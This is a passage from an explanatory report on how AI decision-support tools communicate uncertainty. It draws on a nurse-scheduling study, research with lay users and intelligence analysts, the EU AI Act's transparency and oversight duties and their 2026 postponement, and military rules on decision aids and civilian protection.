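Participants then had to name the days that matched various descriptions. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and fall when people name incorrect days or miss correct ones.

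| | Line only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest demand for care | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most certain forecast of demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Least certain forecast of absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

People could read the forecasts but not the uncertainty. They often looked at how high the band reached instead of how wide it was. Suppose the band runs from 2 to 6 absences on Monday and from 6 to 8 on Tuesday. Monday's forecast is less certain, but someone making this mistake would say Tuesday's is. Participants kept making this mistake after reading the note.

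Adding the band significantly reduced people's confidence in their decisions. That isn't necessarily bad, since a planner should be less confident about an uncertain day. But participants rated their confidence only once for each version, so it's unclear whether it fell specifically on the uncertain days. Confidence also had no clear relationship to how well participants answered the questions.

Confidence seemed to recover partly when people saw the past forecasts. This could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone used that version last. One participant said they felt a little more confident by the third time.

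### What the planners asked for

Of 44 comments about the band and its explanatory note, 23 were negative and 5 positive. One participant wanted a simple line showing trends. Another asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty. Nine wanted more explanation of the forecasts, such as why the system had picked a particular day.

One planner did see a use for the band, which was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. The width of the band can determine how many. Suppose that being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many. By the same reasoning as for the action threshold, the planner should schedule enough nurses to meet demand with a probability of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If the most likely demand is 5 nurses and forecast errors follow a bell curve, this gives:

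95% range of 3 to 7: 5 + 0.84 × (2 / 1.96) ≈ 5.9, so 6 nurses

95% range of 1 to 9: 5 + 0.84 × (4 / 1.96) ≈ 6.7, so 7 nurses

Few planners will do this calculation, but software could do it and suggest the extra nurse. Rollwagen and colleagues similarly propose that displays link high uncertainty to a specific planning step. They also suggest written warnings and worked examples, but have not tested any of these changes. In LeClerc's road-salting game, players soon stopped following recommendations that came without a probability.

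Participants liked explanations much more than uncertainty bands. In a second task, the prototype suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Of 49 comments about explanations, 32 were positive and 4 negative. Yet people accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was practically the same.

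The reasons did change where people looked. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people treated the reasons as reassurance and checked the plan less. This would matter if some of the advice was bad, but the study did not separate good advice from bad, so it can't show whether the reasons made people's reliance on the advice more or less appropriate.

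Participants also wanted the system to consider colleagues' wishes and qualifications, and a person to make the final decision. These requests fit together because a manager may know things the software doesn't, such as that a nurse needs Friday off. A display could list what the software left out, so the manager knows where to look for mistakes.

The study involved only one hospital, and the researchers drew the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the questions. Planners who had used real forecasts for several months might have found the bands more useful or learned to ignore them.

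### Lay users and intelligence analysts

People without special expertise reacted more favourably in *Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its 17 participants worked on a house-price task with three kinds of support: an interactive chart, a system's predictions, and the same predictions with information about their uncertainty. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, the uncertainty information prompted participants to reason more deliberately, which reduced overreliance. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) add in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that participants reported slowing down.

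A small qualitative study like this is better evidence of how people reasoned than of how much their reliance changed. Slower reasoning also takes time, which the Patriot crews didn't have. But one participant in the nurse-scheduling study said that writing a plan takes a day or more, so a few minutes of extra thought would add little to that time.

Dreslin and Baweja, who work at a US national laboratory, planned to ask intelligence analysts what they need. Their study concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. When they published the design in July 2025, the study was still under ethical review and they had not interviewed anyone.

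They proposed to recruit analysts at four national laboratories and interview each one in three stages:

1. The analyst describes how they interpret and communicate uncertainty in their current work.
2. The analyst looks at examples of model output that show uncertainty in different ways, and comments on what each means and which they prefer.
3. The analyst answers questions about their background and experience.

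The first stage could reveal misunderstandings that a test of displays would miss. For example, an analyst might call a report uncertain because its source is unreliable, while a model's figure reflects only how probable its wording is. The second stage can't show which display leads to better analysis. Dreslin and Baweja suggest a later experiment to compare how different displays affect trust, reliance and accuracy.

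Other research gives reasons not to rely on preferences alone. Dhami and colleagues (2025) found that intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences in verbal probabilities than to differences in graphics, but interpreted both inconsistently. An analyst could therefore misread even the format they prefer.

Dreslin and Baweja also describe a medical system that addressed the planners' complaint that they didn't know what to do. Schaekermann and colleagues (2020) had an assistant show experts which cases needed attention by highlighting those on which experts were likely to disagree. It also presented arguments for the conflicting answers, which the experts could check. They then reviewed a larger share of the highlighted cases.

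### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that assess loan applications or form part of medical devices. The law distinguishes the provider, usually the developer, from the deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes of July 2026, includes these duties:

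- Under Article 13, providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the accuracy found in tests, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where applicable, they must also explain how to interpret the output.
- Under Article 14, providers must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.
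- Under Article 15, the system must be accurate enough for its purpose and perform consistently throughout its lifetime. Its instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence figure for each piece of advice. A provider could state in the manual that the system is right 80% of the time, and the operator would still not know which recommendations to doubt. Someone could argue that operators need individual figures to "correctly interpret" some systems, as Article 14 puts it. But under the same article, providers need only do what is "appropriate and proportionate", so the requirement may differ between a cancer detector and a system that sorts job applications.

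The articles don't mention calibration either. If a system is right only 70% of the time when it displays "95%", the display would seem to conflict with the duty to help people interpret the output, but the Act doesn't specify how close the two numbers must be.

The Act also leaves open the choice of accuracy measure. A manual for the Epic sepsis model could give only the AUC, so doctors wouldn't know what share of its alerts are false. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage better measurement methods. Technical standards could settle more of the details, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that they are late.

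Article 13 also does not ensure that the instructions reach the operator. The provider gives them to the deployer, so a hospital may have a correct description of the system's limits that a doctor on the night shift has never seen. Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system, but a provider might try to satisfy the article's provision on automation bias with a permanent notice like the ones on chatbots.

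The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%. But if both look at the same blurred picture, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 10%.

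### Postponed dates and weaker training duties

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of them would have taken effect, and postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

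AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the new date for the Annex III uses and notes that the delay doesn't apply to some other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

The amendments also weaken a general duty to train staff. Article 4 previously required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. A bank could probably meet the new duty by offering a course, even if some of its loan officers learned little from it.

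Article 26, as adopted in 2024, separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify what those overseers should know about uncertainty, such as what a confidence figure refers to or when it stops being reliable.

### Military rules

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the convoy commander's decision aid. The commander would still have to obey international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, holds that people can't transfer their obligations under it to a machine. The ICRC wants decision-support tools to assist human judgment rather than replace it.

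Humanitarian law also has a rule about uncertainty. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A screen that displays "enemy, 55%" could make an attack look justified when the doubt should prevent it. The protocol doesn't set a percentage at which doubt ends, so developers can't build a legal threshold into the display.

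Military policies mostly require that operators understand the system and are trained to use it. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. It also requires training on the system's limits in realistic conditions. This could have helped the officer in Hawley's account of the second Patriot accident, who did not realise that the launchers would fire once they were ready. But the directive is about weapon systems, so it would not cover a route-planning aid.

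A 2023 US declaration on military AI, endorsed by Britain and dozens of other countries, is broader but not legally binding. It asks states to train people who use such systems or approve their use to understand what the systems can and can't do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Britain's 2022 principles for defence AI require developers to explicitly include ways of understanding a system and its output in the system's design. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses.

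Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly recommends a clear scope for each military decision-support system and warns about biased data and overreliance. A clear scope is especially useful for context uncertainty, because a commander can compare "tested on paved roads in dry weather" with the road ahead. These policies do not require a confidence figure for each recommendation. Requiring training also doesn't guarantee that it works, as the US Army found when it retrained its Patriot crews.

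### Could these tools protect civilians?

Decision-support tools could reduce civilian harm by catching mistakes people make under pressure. Dreslin and Baweja describe how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Officers reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship to attack, although its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The official investigation found that the ship's own data showed the airliner climbing. A tool that compared the crew's reports with the data and displayed the contradiction might have prevented the attack.

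The ICRC accepts that AI decision-support systems could help people comply with the law and reduce risks to civilians by collecting and analysing information faster and more widely. It also warns that relying too much on their output could lead to worse decisions or violations.

A tool that makes each attack more accurate can still increase total harm. Suppose it reduces the share of attacks that hit the wrong target from 10% to 5%, but also lets a force find targets so quickly that it carries out 300 attacks instead of 100. Mistaken attacks then rise from 10 to 15. Whether this happens depends on what the force would have done without the tool, which outsiders can rarely establish. A confidence figure beside each target doesn't show the total number of mistaken attacks.

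### Requests by kind of uncertainty

The requests and rules cover behaviour, context and outcome unevenly:

| | Behaviour | Context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse planners | Why the system picked a day or suggested a change | Wishes and qualifications the system leaves out | What to do when demand or absences are uncertain |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy in tests and help with interpreting the output | Foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy | Foreseeable circumstances that may lead to harm |
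| Military policies | What the system can and can't do | Defined uses and training in realistic conditions | Little beyond the general duty to protect civilians |

The rules cover outcome uncertainty least. A provider must warn about foreseeable risks, but Articles 13 to 15 don't require an estimate of what will happen if someone follows the advice. (When a system's output is itself a prediction of an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, its stated accuracy covers part of this.)

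The rules on context uncertainty are more detailed, but mostly concern documents and training that people receive before they use the system. A manual may state that accuracy falls in snow, and the operator must remember this when it snows. Articles 13 to 15 don't explicitly require an on-screen warning when conditions fall outside those the provider tested.

Developers may also be unable to estimate outcomes on their own. For example, the chance that a ward will be short of nurses depends on whether the manager can call in a colleague at an hour's notice, and the hospital knows more about that than the developer does.
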